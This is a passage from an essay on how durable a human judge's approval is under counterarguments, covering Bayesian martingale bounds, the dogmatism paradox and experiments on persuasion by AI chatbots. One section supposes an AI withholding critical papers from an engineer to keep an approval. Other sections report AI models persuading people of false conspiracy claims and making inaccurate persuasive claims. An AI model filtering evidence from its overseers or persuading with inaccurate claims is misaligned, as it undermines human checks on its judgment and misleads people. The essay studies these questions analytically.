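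Two engineers could likewise both be 95% confident that the cracks exist, one because of a single inspection and the other because of twenty. By Ville's inequality, each has at most a 10% chance of ever dropping to 50% confidence. But one more inspection that finds no cracks would probably lower the first engineer's confidence far more. The AI would be right to expect the second engineer's approval to last longer, as long as the new evidence is of a kind on the list. If the technicians calibrated the instruments for all twenty inspections against the same faulty reference block, learning about the block could cast doubt on all twenty results at once.

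### Arguments that add no new facts

Many objections give the engineer no new information about the bridge. A colleague might point out that a load calculation already on the engineer's desk is missing a factor of two. The engineer had all the numbers and could have found the mistake alone.

A perfect Bayesian would never need such an objection. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, as every mathematical truth does. Under the laws of probability, a claim can't be less probable than something that implies it. So a Bayesian would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2 before calculating anything. Real people aren't "logically omniscient" in this way, and the usual derivation of the martingale property doesn't cover cases where they notice a consequence of what they already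 know.

Garrabrant and colleagues developed a theory of logical inductors, which are reasoners who learn mathematics gradually. The theory treats credences as market prices. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 70 cents represents a credence of 70%. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trading strategy that a computer can run efficiently could make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount.

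If traders could predict that a price would rise tomorrow, they could buy today and profit. This suggests that something like the martingale property should hold, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that it does. Let φₙ be the statement under consideration on day n, and let f(n) be some later day. Then

Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ[P_f(n)(φₙ)],

where Pₙ is the reasoner's credence on day n, Eₙ is its expectation on day n, and the gap between the two sides shrinks to zero as n grows. As *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) puts it, logical inductors don't expect their future beliefs to be wrong, on net, in any particular direction.

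This shows that, in principle, someone can be ignorant of many logical consequences without expecting to change their mind in a predictable direction. But the guarantee applies only in the long run, so we can't infer anything from it about a particular engineer looking at a particular calculation on a given day. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their results come with poor bounds on how quickly the errors shrink, and they call their algorithm impractical.

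Small errors can weaken the bound from Ville's inequality if they accumulate. Suppose each argument can raise the engineer's expected doubt by up to 0.1 percentage points. Over 100 arguments, this adds up to as much as 10 percentage points. The chance that an engineer who starts at 95% confidence falls to 50% is then at most (0.05 + 0.1)/0.5, or 30%, instead of 10%.

### Possibilities nobody had considered

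Before learning about the reference block, the engineer may never have considered that two instruments could share a calibration fault. A Bayesian who learns something rules out possibilities and rescales the probabilities of the rest, but this can't add a possibility that was missing from the start. When somebody raises a new possibility, the engineer has to decide how much probability to give it and which of the old possibilities should lose some. Bayes' rule doesn't determine either choice, so nothing ensures that the changes will average out to zero.

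The missing possibility can make a calculated limit far too low. Suppose the engineer is 99% confident after considering every possibility they can think of. By Ville's inequality, the chance that their credence ever falls to half is at most 2%. But if something nobody had considered overturns one in ten approvals of this kind, the real chance is at least 10%. *Divisible Updating* includes the same kind of restriction, saying that Bayesian beliefs eventually converge on the truth in correctly specified models.

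The engineer could sensibly set aside some probability for "something I haven't thought of", and a record of how often surprises overturned similar approvals would help in choosing the amount. But the engineer also needs to know how likely each piece of evidence, such as the matching readings, would be if that possibility were true. This is hard to estimate for an explanation that nobody has yet described.

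### Judges who are not calibrated Bayesians

The probabilities in Ville's inequality are the engineer's own, so an AI can use them to predict reversals only if the engineer is well calibrated. Suppose only 80% of the claims the engineer is 95% confident in are true, and later investigations always reveal the truth. Then the engineer will eventually withdraw at least 20% of these approvals, twice Ville's limit. An AI that knew this could start from 80% instead, which raises the limit to 40%. But it would also have to correct every later credence, because the engineer may be overconfident in a different way after hearing an objection.

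People can also make systematic errors when they combine old evidence with new. *Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019) models people who give too little weight to what they believed before. Under a natural interpretation of the model, their beliefs keep shifting with the latest evidence. They can also lose confidence in a claim after hearing something in its favor. For example, an engineer who is 95% confident that there are cracks has odds of 19 to 1. Evidence that is twice as likely if there are cracks as if there are none should raise these odds to 38 to 1, or 97%. If the engineer first shrinks the old odds to their square root, about 4.4 to 1, the same evidence brings them to only 8.7 to 1, or 90%.

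According to Augenblick and Rabin, this bias and overreaction to new evidence tend to make beliefs move too much, while confirmation bias and underreaction tend to make them move too little. A judge who underreacts might keep a verdict through many objections only because they give each objection too little weight.

An opponent can do the most damage if the judge mistakes related evidence for independent evidence. In *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2022) study a person who understands how reliable each source is but assumes the sources are independent. They prove that a persuader who can send enough signals can lead this person to almost any belief with a probability approaching 100%.

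Suppose the engineer starts with 50% credence that the bridge has cracks and will cancel the replacement if that credence falls to one third. Three inspectors will each report whether the bridge has cracks, and each is right two times out of three. The bridge does have cracks, but somebody who wants to mislead the engineer coordinates the reports. Half the time, all three inspectors report cracks. The rest of the time, one inspector, chosen at random, reports cracks and the other two report none.

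Each inspector still reports cracks exactly two times out of three, so an audit of any one of them would find nothing wrong. In the second case, the engineer lets the one report of cracks offset one of the two reports of no cracks. The remaining report comes from a source that is right two times out of three, so the engineer's credence that the bridge has cracks falls to one third, and the engineer cancels. If the bridge has no cracks, the persuader uses the opposite pattern to raise that credence to two thirds.

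Levy and colleagues calculate that this trick fools the person half the time, compared with one third of the time for a single report. With ten sources that are each right 60% of the time, it works two times out of three. A judge who knew about the coordination could not be fooled this way. In the example with three inspectors, such a judge would know that a unanimous report is always true and that the majority in a split report is always wrong.

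Levy and colleagues describe their analysis as a worst case, since the persuader may have any number of sources and the person suspects no connection between them. But people can mistake connected sources for independent ones without anyone intending it. When the engineer treated the second instrument as independent confirmation of the first, neither the engineer nor the AI knew that the two instruments shared a reference block.

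## Staying confident when unheard counterarguments exist

People often know that objections exist without knowing what they are. Suppose the engineer, who is confident that the bridge has dangerous cracks, finds a list of forty papers on crack detection. Some of the titles criticize the method the city's inspectors used, and the engineer has read none of the papers. If the list shouldn't affect the engineer's confidence, it seems that anyone may ignore objections they haven't heard. But if the list should destroy that confidence, the rest of us can hardly believe anything either, because there are unread papers on almost every subject.

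### The dogmatism paradox

The philosopher Gilbert Harman (1973), in *Thought, Selections*, presents an argument for ignoring the papers, which he owes to Saul Kripke. In the engineer's case it runs as follows:

1. I know that the bridge has dangerous cracks.
2. Any evidence against the cracks is therefore evidence against something true, so I know that it is misleading.
3. I should disregard evidence that I know is misleading.
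4. So I may disregard any future evidence against the cracks.

Each step looks reasonable, but the conclusion would allow anyone who knows something to ignore all further evidence against it. Harman answers that new evidence can destroy knowledge. Suppose the cracks are real, and one of the papers contains fabricated measurements that seem to show the bridge is sound. Before reading the paper, the engineer knows about the cracks, and so knows that any evidence against them is misleading. After reading it, the engineer no longer has good enough reason to believe in the cracks, so they no longer know that the paper is misleading and can't dismiss it on that ground.

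This doesn't explain what is wrong with taking precautions against losing the knowledge while one still has it. Salow (2024) points out in *Fallibility and Dogmatism* that someone could avoid everyone who disagrees, or take a pill that prevents a change of mind. The engineer might reason that reading the papers can't help. If the papers support the belief about the cracks, the engineer just keeps it, and if they are strong evidence against it, the engineer loses a true belief.

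Salow uses a suitcase to explain the mistake. You pick it up and judge that it weighs about 15 kilograms. You believe that it weighs less than 18, but you allow that it might weigh more than 17.5. If you checked whether it does, you would give up your belief only if the suitcase weighed more than 17.5 kilograms, and in that case the belief may well be false. The mistake is to assume that, because you think your belief is true, checking could only make you lose a true belief. In the same way, the papers would change a rational engineer's mind only if they contained strong evidence against the cracks, and then there would be a good chance that the engineer was wrong.

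In 2014, the philosopher Maria Lasonen-Aarnio described another problem for Harman, which involves weak evidence. A mildly critical paper might leave the engineer's knowledge intact. The engineer would then still know that the paper was misleading, but it seems that they should become slightly less confident. *The Dogmatism Puzzle Undone* (Simpson 2024) avoids this problem by rejecting step 2. In Simpson's example, Elena knows there is an exam tomorrow because her teacher said so. She also realizes that if her reliable friend Bobbie told her the teacher had canceled it, she would have no good reason to think Bobbie was wrong. Simpson concludes that she can't know in advance that all evidence against the exam is misleading. The drawback is that Elena would know there is an exam but not be in a position to know something that follows from it in one step, since in this debate evidence against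 a truth is misleading by definition.

### Unopened letters

Harman thinks that misleading evidence can destroy knowledge even before the person sees it. Suppose your friend Donald is spending the summer in Italy, as he told you he would. He now wants you to think he is in California, so he writes letters saying so and has someone mail them to you from San Francisco. Two of them are lying unopened in your pile of mail. Harman says that you don't know Donald is in Italy, but that you would know if Donald had written the same letters and never sent them. He admits that he can't give a general rule for telling such cases apart. Goldberg argues in *Unpossessed evidence revisited* that Harman would have said your belief is still justified, so the cases concern only knowledge.

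Harman concludes from these cases that we may infer a conclusion only if we also infer that there is no undermining evidence we lack. By this principle, an engineer who concludes that the bridge has cracks must also infer that the unread papers contain nothing that undermines that conclusion.

Harman shows that some true statement would always change the engineer's mind, so the position can't be that none would. Suppose a lottery has a million tickets and number 4,031 is going to win. Then "either ticket 4,031 will win or the bridge has no dangerous cracks" is true. If an engineer who is 95% confident in the cracks learned this and nothing else, their confidence would fall to about 0.002%, because the bridge is far more likely to be sound than this ticket is to win. Nobody would think the engineer should worry about statements like this one, but it is hard to say which unheard evidence they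 should worry about.

### Ballantyne's three arguments

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne argues that merely knowing about evidence we lack can make a belief unreasonable. In *Unpossessed Evidence*, Milburn (2023) sets out and rejects three of Ballantyne's arguments. They rely on the idea of a defeater, which here means something that makes a belief unreasonable when we add it to the evidence for that belief. Each argument has three premises, and the last is always that nothing removes the doubt raised by the first two.

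The first premise of the meta-defeater argument is that having evidence of a defeater for *some* body of evidence is itself a defeater for *any* body of evidence. The second premise is that we have such evidence. The engineer has it, since someone who had read only the critical papers would have reason to doubt the cracks. Milburn thinks the first premise is false. He imagines a layperson who finds a good objection to one view of government deficits, adopts the opposite view, and then finds a good objection to that. It doesn't follow that nobody has good evidence about deficits.

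The overlooked defeater argument has two premises. The first is that a belief has a defeater if we have reason to think we have very likely missed defeaters for it. The second is that we do have reason to think this, because we have seen so little of the evidence. Milburn rejects the second premise. A philosopher who knows that heavy smoking is linked to lung disease has seen almost none of the medical evidence, but has no reason to expect the rest to count against the link. Everyone has seen only a small part of the evidence, including people whose beliefs would stand up to all of it, so this alone doesn't show that a particular belief is at risk of being defeated.

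The doubtful fairness argument rests on an analogy between evidence and an opinion poll. Its first premise is that a belief has a defeater if we have reason to deny or doubt that our evidence is a fair sample, meaning one drawn so that every sample of that size was equally likely. The second is that we do have reason to doubt this. The second premise is plainly true of the engineer, who didn't choose inspection reports at random. But Milburn denies that we need a fair sample. A poll is meant to match the proportions in the population, whereas one decisive piece of evidence can outweigh a hundred weak ones. Someone new to the debate about free will would do better to read twelve classic articles, recommended by specialists on opposing sides, than twelve chosen at random.

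Milburn still thinks that unread evidence can be a problem, but proposes a narrower argument. Pat, a 16-year-old, reads the psychologist B. F. Skinner, spends months looking for flaws, and becomes a convinced behaviorist. Then she hears that Noam Chomsky has attacked behaviorism and that some scientists agree with him. Pat doesn't know his arguments, but she has reason to think that he can judge the evidence and might be right. Milburn calls someone like Chomsky a respectable inquirer. He argues that we shouldn't believe a claim outright, that is, take it for granted in all our reasoning, if we know that respectable inquirers have evidence we lack and think it justifies doubting the claim. The argument doesn't apply to an unread flat-earth book.

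On this view, the forty papers matter if competent engineers wrote them and think they cast doubt on whether this bridge has cracks. The engineer could still think cracks are very likely, which may be enough to justify replacing the bridge. The engineer could also go back to believing outright that the bridge has cracks, given independent grounds for dismissing the papers, such as a specialist's assurance that the criticisms fail. Having answered earlier objections would count as such grounds only if there were enough of them and the new ones were similar.

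Milburn's argument depends partly on the idea that a justified outright belief would entitle Pat to dismiss Chomsky's arguments without hearing them. That is close to the inference Harman rejects, so a follower of Harman could say that Pat may keep her belief as long as she is willing to listen. But Milburn also argues that the amount of evidence we need depends on the situation. A newspaper reader may believe an eyewitness report of a murder, while a juror who hears the same testimony has to consider the other evidence too.

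### Keeping a belief without an answer

Suppose the engineer reads one of the papers, finds every step convincing, and can't say what is wrong with it. Fantl (2024), in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind*, argues that even this doesn't always require them to become less confident. First, a person can sometimes know a claim is true even if they can't find the flaw in an argument against it. Few people can say what is wrong with Zeno's arguments that nothing moves, but everyone knows that things move. Second, people should do whatever their knowledge gives them a decisive reason to do, so someone who knows a glass contains petrol shouldn't drink from it. Third, the fact that an argument is misleading is normally a decisive reason not to be influenced by it. Fantl therefore accepts the conclusion of the dogmatism paradox in some cases, including controversial ones, such as who shot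 President Kennedy.

Fantl also thinks that amateurs can sometimes dismiss an argument more easily than experts. If an expert finds no flaw, perhaps there isn't one, but an amateur would expect to miss a flaw even if there were one. Ballantyne objects that an amateur's sense of what is obvious is unreliable because it doesn't come from a representative sample of the evidence. He also suggests that if an expert would have to become less confident, the amateur should too. Fantl replies that amateurs can have excellent support for a belief, as most people do for the belief that the earth goes around the sun. He concedes that they may lose their knowledge if they learn that experts can't find the flaw either.

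An obvious objection to Fantl's principle is that people who are wrong also think they know. Fantl compares the principle to the rule that you can give a dish without peanuts to someone with a peanut allergy. The rule is true even though someone who is mistaken about the ingredients could kill a guest by following it. This is a fair defense, but it doesn't help an engineer find out whether they are mistaken.

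Scott Alexander's reason for not listening to some arguments doesn't require him to know that he is right. In Slate Star Codex's *[REPOST] Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, he describes reading the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky as a young man and finding him obviously correct. Next he read the rebuttals, which seemed obviously correct too, as did the replies to them. He stopped going back and forth after reading other fringe authors, who were about as convincing as Velikovsky but contradicted one another. Since they couldn't all be right, he concluded that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history, and decided to believe the professors.

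Alexander points out that this is what a Bayesian should do. If someone finds false arguments in a field just as convincing as true ones, they learn nothing from finding an argument convincing. The policy is also compatible with Salow's solution to the paradox, which assumes that people will respond to evidence rationally and allows that avoiding evidence may be sensible when they won't. Alexander applies the policy only to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, though he thinks most people should use it more widely. He admits that it has a drawback, because only people who take strange arguments seriously can discover that something basic is wrong.

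### Who hears all the arguments

The engineer could ask what people think after hearing all the arguments, instead of judging the arguments directly, but those people may be unusual. In *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, Noosphere89 (2025) quotes the economist Philip Trammell's explanation that most people who find the first arguments for an unusual claim unconvincing stop there. Only those already somewhat persuaded go on to the next round, where the same thing happens.

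Suppose an argument has ten steps, 1,000 people start reading it, and a fifth of the remaining readers reject each step and leave. About 134 people reach the last step and about 107 accept it. So whether or not the conclusion is true, 80% of those who heard the whole argument believe it, although only 11% of those who started do, and the believers can point out that each skeptic rejected a step that most people accept.

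The same question came up after a survey by the philosopher Helen de Cruz found that most philosophers of religion believe in God. According to exapologist's *Interesting Discussion of the Results of Helen de Cruz's Recent Survey* (2012), the main reason people gave for not deferring to this majority was that self-selection and biased evaluation might explain why most of these philosophers are believers.

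A commenter called Raemon objects to Trammell's explanation, saying that we can also look at how well the critics argue. Raemon became more worried about the risks of AI partly because prominent skeptics didn't seem to understand the main points. Poor criticism is some evidence for a claim, but the same selection affects it. If the early arguments for a claim are bad, good critics may stop reading before they reach the later ones, which then go unanswered.

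An AI could be misled in this way about its own explanations. Even if most people who finish reading its case for replacing bridges approve, the AI doesn't know what those who stopped partway would have decided if they had kept reading.

### When the AI has already heard the arguments

The engineer doesn't know what is in the forty papers, but the AI may have read them all and may have thought of objections that nobody has published. In that case, the AI is mostly uncertain about how the engineer would respond to them.

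Harman's answer to the paradox doesn't apply to an AI in this position. An engineer who read the fabricated measurements would no longer know that they are misleading. The AI has already read them, discovered the fabrication, and still knows about the cracks. If it expects the paper to convince the engineer, it seems to have a good reason to keep the engineer from reading it.

But an AI that wrongly thinks it knows about the cracks would withhold the papers that could correct its mistake. If it passes on only the objections it considers sound, the engineer's approval is no longer much of a check on its judgment. The AI could instead show the engineer the paper together with the evidence of fabrication. The engineer could then notice if the AI is wrong, but the AI might lose a correct approval if the engineer finds the paper more convincing than the evidence against it.

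The engineer may not have time to read the papers and may ask the AI whether the criticisms fail. Milburn would allow a reliable source to settle that question, provided its testimony is independent of the engineer's original reasons. An AI that recommended the replacement isn't very independent, because an error in its understanding of cracks could affect both the recommendation and its assessment of the papers.

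An objection that only the AI has thought of, and hasn't shared, is a bit like a letter that Donald never sent. But the AI could mention it in the next conversation, and somebody else could think of it independently.

### When the judge refuses to listen

Suppose the engineer approves the replacement and then refuses to hear anything more. In the notation used earlier, V never changes, so the approval survives every further argument. An AI could predict this with great confidence, even if the engineer had decided by tossing a coin.

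Listening to objections can make decisions more or less accurate. Suppose an engineer makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 950 right. If objections would reverse 30 of the 50 wrong decisions and 19 of the 950 right ones, listening raises the number right to 961. But if a skilled persuader can reverse 60% of all decisions, right or wrong, listening leaves only 410 right. At this level of initial accuracy, listening helps only if objections are more than 19 times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one.

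A rational engineer would allow for this and change a verdict only when the objection was strong enough. Salow cites a 1967 result by the statistician I. J. Good that gathering free evidence and responding to it rationally is always the best policy on average, though some of Good's assumptions may be too strong. Refusing to listen is therefore useful mainly to judges who expect to mishandle the arguments or don't have time for them. Refusing can protect their existing accuracy but can't correct any of the 50 wrong decisions.

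Refusing to listen also makes a verdict's survival weaker evidence that it is right. In the first example, the engineer who listens keeps 951 of the original verdicts, and 931 of those, or about 98%, are right, so an AI that sees one of them survive has some reason to trust it more than before. The engineer who refuses keeps all 1,000, of which 95% are right, so the AI learns nothing from their survival.

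These two engineers may be hard to distinguish by their verdicts alone. The philosopher Neil Levy (2026), in *When Should we Argue?*, thinks political partisans do respond to arguments, but often so slightly that nobody notices. Similarly, an engineer who keeps approving may be ignoring every objection or losing a little confidence after each one. To find out which, the AI would have to ask for the engineer's confidence as well as their verdict.

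Judges can also refuse to hear only some kinds of argument. The engineer might ignore clever essays by strangers but agree to look at any new inspection. This would keep out many misleading arguments and few good ones, as long as the inspectors were looking for the right problems. But if no inspector had thought to check the reference block and a stranger wrote to suggest it, the engineer would ignore the letter.

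## How often counterarguments change people's minds

The judgment of someone who ignores counterarguments is easy to predict. Most people listen at least a little, so how often an objection changes their verdict matters for an AI that relies on their approval. Psychologists and political scientists have studied this for decades, and several of the largest recent experiments have used AI systems to present the arguments. A conversation of under ten minutes can talk some people out of a conspiracy theory, but many hours of discussion about the dangers of AI barely changed the views of a group of skeptical forecasters.

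### Average shifts and reversals

In most of these experiments, people rate a belief from 0 to 100, see arguments, and rate it again. Researchers usually report the average change, which doesn't show how many people reversed their view. Suppose 100 engineers are each 90% confident that a bridge has dangerous cracks. An objection that lowers them all to 74% moves the average by 16 points, but every engineer still thinks the cracks are more likely than not. An objection that lowers 20 engineers to 10% and leaves the other 80 at 90% also moves the average by 16 points, but now a fifth of them think the bridge probably has no dangerous cracks. Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out, so the average change could be zero even if dozens of people reversed their view.

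People also change their answers when nobody has argued with them, because they misremember their first answer or were never sure of it. An experiment needs a control group that answers the same question twice without hearing any counterarguments, so that these changes can be separated from the ones the counterarguments cause.

### Conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Everyone in the analysis initially rated their belief above 50 on a scale from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Some participants then discussed the theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which had been given their reasons and instructed to change their minds. The rest discussed an unrelated topic with it. The conversations lasted 8.4 minutes on average.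 In the first study, belief fell by 21% among people who discussed their theory and by 1% in the control group. In the second, it fell by 19% among people who discussed their theory and by 3% in the control group.

In the first study, 27.4% of the people who had discussed their theory rated it below 50 afterward, compared with 2.4% of the control group. The counterarguments therefore probably reversed about a quarter of the beliefs.

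When Costello, Pennycook and Rand contacted the participants again after ten days and after two months, average belief in the theory had not noticeably recovered. Even if everyone who dropped out had gone back to their original view, the effect would still have been 12.7 points. The new opinions held up against whatever people came across in two ordinary months, though nobody tried to argue them back into the theory.

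The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because the published data contained errors. In 2026 *Science* published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which explains that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data covering 748 people in the first study and 1,346 in the second, and again reported that the drop was about 20% and lasted two months. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have also reproduced the result in two independent experiments. So the main finding looks sound, though the share of people who crossed the midpoint may change slightly.

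Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election. Talking with an AI about the claims lowered their confidence in them more than an unrelated conversation or a plain statement that the claims were wrong. Confidence fell most among the firmest believers, though it also had the most room to fall. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports a similar effect for theories that were only days old, among 472 people after the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and 1,042 after the assassination of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. In some analyses but not others, these people were also less likely to believe different conspiracy theories one to two months later.

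The details of the conversation seem to matter fairly little. *Just the facts* describes an experiment in which 1,297 people each had one of eight versions of the conversation, and the effect held in most versions. In *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, Dolan (2025) describes another experiment, in which it made no difference whether people thought the AI was a machine or a person.

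### Arguing for the false side

People who gave up a conspiracy theory were mostly moving toward the truth, so these results might suggest that correct verdicts are harder to overturn than wrong ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against it. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false.

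In the first of four studies, 1,092 people talked to a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points on average when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The two groups had started out alike, so what a typical participant believed at the end depended a good deal on which side the AI happened to take. Across all four studies, the estimated gap between final beliefs after arguments for and against was 39.1 points for the quarter of participants who were easiest to move and 17.5 points for the quarter who were hardest to move.

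The truth did have some advantage. In the first study, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favor. After a misleading conversation, the researchers told participants about the deception, and the AI refuted its false claims. Belief then fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. One person's confidence that the government uses aircraft trails to control people's behavior rose from 49% to 99% after the misleading conversation, then fell to 10% after the correction.

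These participants lost their doubts during the first conversation, but on average they regained them after a correction. However, the correction came immediately, before anyone had to act on the new belief, and from a source that had just admitted to misleading them.

In the third study, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. It still lowered belief by 11.0 points when arguing against the theories, but raised it by only 4.6 points when arguing for them. This was partly because, in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it made no real attempt to and often argued against the theory instead. When it did try, its effect was 64% as large as it was without the instruction, largely because it chose true facts that made the theory seem true.

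### Political opinions

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 participants, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. They had trained some of the models further to be persuasive, and they checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims. The main result, according to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025), was that arguments packed with information persuaded people best, but the most persuasive arguments also tended to be the least accurate.

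According to reading notes on *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, the most persuasive setup moved opinions by 15.9 percentage points on average and by 26.1 among people who had initially disagreed, and 30% of its claims were inaccurate. When the researchers told GPT-4o to focus on providing information, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. A model that has to produce many facts in a few minutes may run out of good ones, so this doesn't prove that false claims persuade better than true ones. Still, an AI shouldn't take its success in persuading the engineer as a sign that its arguments were sound.

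According to the same notes, tailoring the message to the individual added less than half a percentage point on average. This is mildly reassuring if an opponent knows a few things about the judge, but it may not apply to an AI that has watched the engineer respond to objections for years.

The effects also faded more than those on conspiracy beliefs, with only 36–42% of the original shift remaining after a month. It isn't clear why, but people may hear more about public sector pay or mortgage rates in a month than about the moon landing. Some people who change their minds about politics will return to their earlier views without anyone persuading them to, and an approval the engineer gives right after a conversation may not last either.

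Counterarguments seem to move people much more on less entrenched issues. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment with more than 2,000 people in which likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points toward Kamala Harris after about six minutes with an AI that favored her. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*, support among skeptics rose by nearly 15 points when the researchers had an AI argue for a ballot measure on legalizing psychedelics, an issue that divided the parties less.

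### Moral judgments

The experiments on conspiracies and politics don't show whether people respond to the arguments or to somebody recommending a view. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tried to separate the two in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, using everyday dilemmas. In one, a person has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then learns it would sell for $300 online.

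In their second study, 490 people in Britain judged a dilemma, tried out an AI adviser, and judged the dilemma again after reading its advice. Judgments moved by 18.5 points on a 100-point scale, counting movement in either direction. The researchers had made the adviser give some participants useless answers in the earlier exchanges. For example, one person who asked about teammates who weren't doing their share was advised to hold daily interpretive dance sessions. These participants trusted the adviser less, but the researchers found no sign that its later advice influenced them less.

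In the third study, the adviser recommended the selfish option to all 663 participants. One group also got sensible reasons, another got absurd ones, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated, and a third got only the recommendation and a restatement of the dilemma. The recommendation and restatement moved judgments 6.9 points toward the selfish option, and adding sensible reasons made no significant difference. The absurd reasons moved judgments 6.9 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people go along with a recommendation unless something about it looks obviously wrong. But the restatement mentioned the higher price, which may have been reason enough.

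On a scale from −50 (selfish) to 50 (generous), the average verdict in the two groups that received the bare recommendation or sensible reasons fell from 25.3 to 16.9 but did not reverse. But if the engineer approves the replacement partly because an AI recommended it, a second AI that recommends the opposite could weaken the approval without saying anything new about the steel.

In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) used 135 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the person telling the story is at fault. Each of 2,159 participants judged two conflicts, and some then saw how the forum's users had voted, without any reasons or recommendations. Among those who saw the votes, 15.9% of judgments weakened, meaning that the participant changed the verdict or became less confident in it, compared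 with 5.3% in the control group. Of the judgments in the minority, 27.3% weakened, compared with 7.9% of those in the majority.

### Non-attitudes

Someone whose judgment shifts this easily may not have had a real opinion to begin with. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people answered the same political question months apart, their answers were often almost unrelated. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, even though they have no opinion.

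Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes in people's ratings of AI responses. They found 44 cases in which someone had rated the same exchange more than once and given scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They attributed 25 of these to non-attitudes. One person, for example, gave the same AI reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues classified another 14 cases as preferences that people had formed on the spot. One person gave scores of 87 and then 54 to an AI's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because the answer seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four of the remaining cases looked like mistakes, and only one looked like a real opinion that hadn't yet settled. We can't infer from these proportions how common non-attitudes are overall, because the researchers examined only inconsistent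 ratings.

If an AI presents an objection between two such ratings, the objection may seem to have changed the rater's mind. To find out whether the engineer has an opinion to change, the AI could ask the same question again after a few weeks, reword it, or change the order of the options. It could also ask related questions and check whether the answers are consistent. Real preferences tend to pass these tests and to predict what people do.

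### Attitudes that resist

Psychologists call an attitude strong if it lasts and resists persuasion, so saying that people keep a view because their attitude is strong is circular. Researchers therefore look for separate signs of strength, such as how important the issue is to the person.

The political scientists Velez and Liu asked people to name, in their own words, a political issue they cared about deeply. The language model GPT-3 then wrote short arguments for that person's position, against it, or both. One experiment compared these core issues with issues that mattered less to the same people. On core issues, attitudes did not differ significantly between people who read opposing arguments and people who read supporting ones. On the less important issues, the results were mixed. Among participants whom the researchers had encouraged to be accurate, those who read arguments on both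 sides ended up 0.38 points less committed on a seven-point scale than those who read only supporting ones. For those who read only opposing arguments, the difference was 0.22 points, small enough to be due to chance.

People also rated arguments for their own side of their core issue 2.69 points stronger than arguments against it, on a seven-point scale. On the less important issue, the gap was only about half a point. Weak writing by GPT-3 probably isn't the whole explanation, because 200 other people compared its arguments with ones from a debating website and preferred GPT-3's 45% of the time. But in a further experiment with longer and more emotional arguments, attitudes shifted by about half a point, so the resistance to single sentences that Velez and Liu found may not extend to a real conversation.

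The Forecasting Research Institute tested a much longer exchange in an adversarial collaboration, a joint project in which people who disagree try to find out why. One group thought AI posed a serious threat to humanity this century. The other was skeptical and consisted mainly of superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting geopolitical events. After many hours of research and debate, neither group's forecasts had moved much, and the skeptics' median estimate of the risk remained around 0.1%.

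The result is weaker evidence of how a randomly chosen forecaster would respond, because the institute chose the skeptics for their skepticism and they had already discussed the subject in an earlier forecasting tournament. Anyone the arguments had persuaded then would not have been in the group. Some commentators still count the result against the arguments for AI risk, since careful people spent a long time on them and weren't convinced.

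The scale also makes some changes hard to see. Going from 0.1% to 1% is a tenfold increase in the estimated risk, but it moves the forecast by less than one percentage point. A Bayesian who starts at 0.1% has at most a 0.2% chance of ever reaching 50%, by Ville's inequality. Groups of perfect reasoners and groups of stubborn ones would both hardly ever reverse a forecast like this, so we can't tell from the absence of reversals which kind of group this was.

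### Arguments that come with counterarguments

Members of the public have changed their views more on the same subject, but not always in the direction the argument supported. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans in total. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power, read an argument that AI is dangerous, and gave a new estimate.

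When each argument came with a list of counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. Many of those who lowered it said they found the argument fairly compelling. AI Impacts left the counterarguments out of its main poll of 500 people. In that poll, 35% of people changed their estimate (20% raised it and 15% lowered it), but the average rose by only about 1.3%.

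The counterarguments probably caused the change of direction, but AI Impacts did not choose at random who saw them, and only 40 people did. Much of the movement may also have been noise. People changed their estimates far more often when they answered with a slider, which is hard to return to exactly the same position. AI Impacts also included a control argument, which claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants found it more compelling than most of the real arguments.

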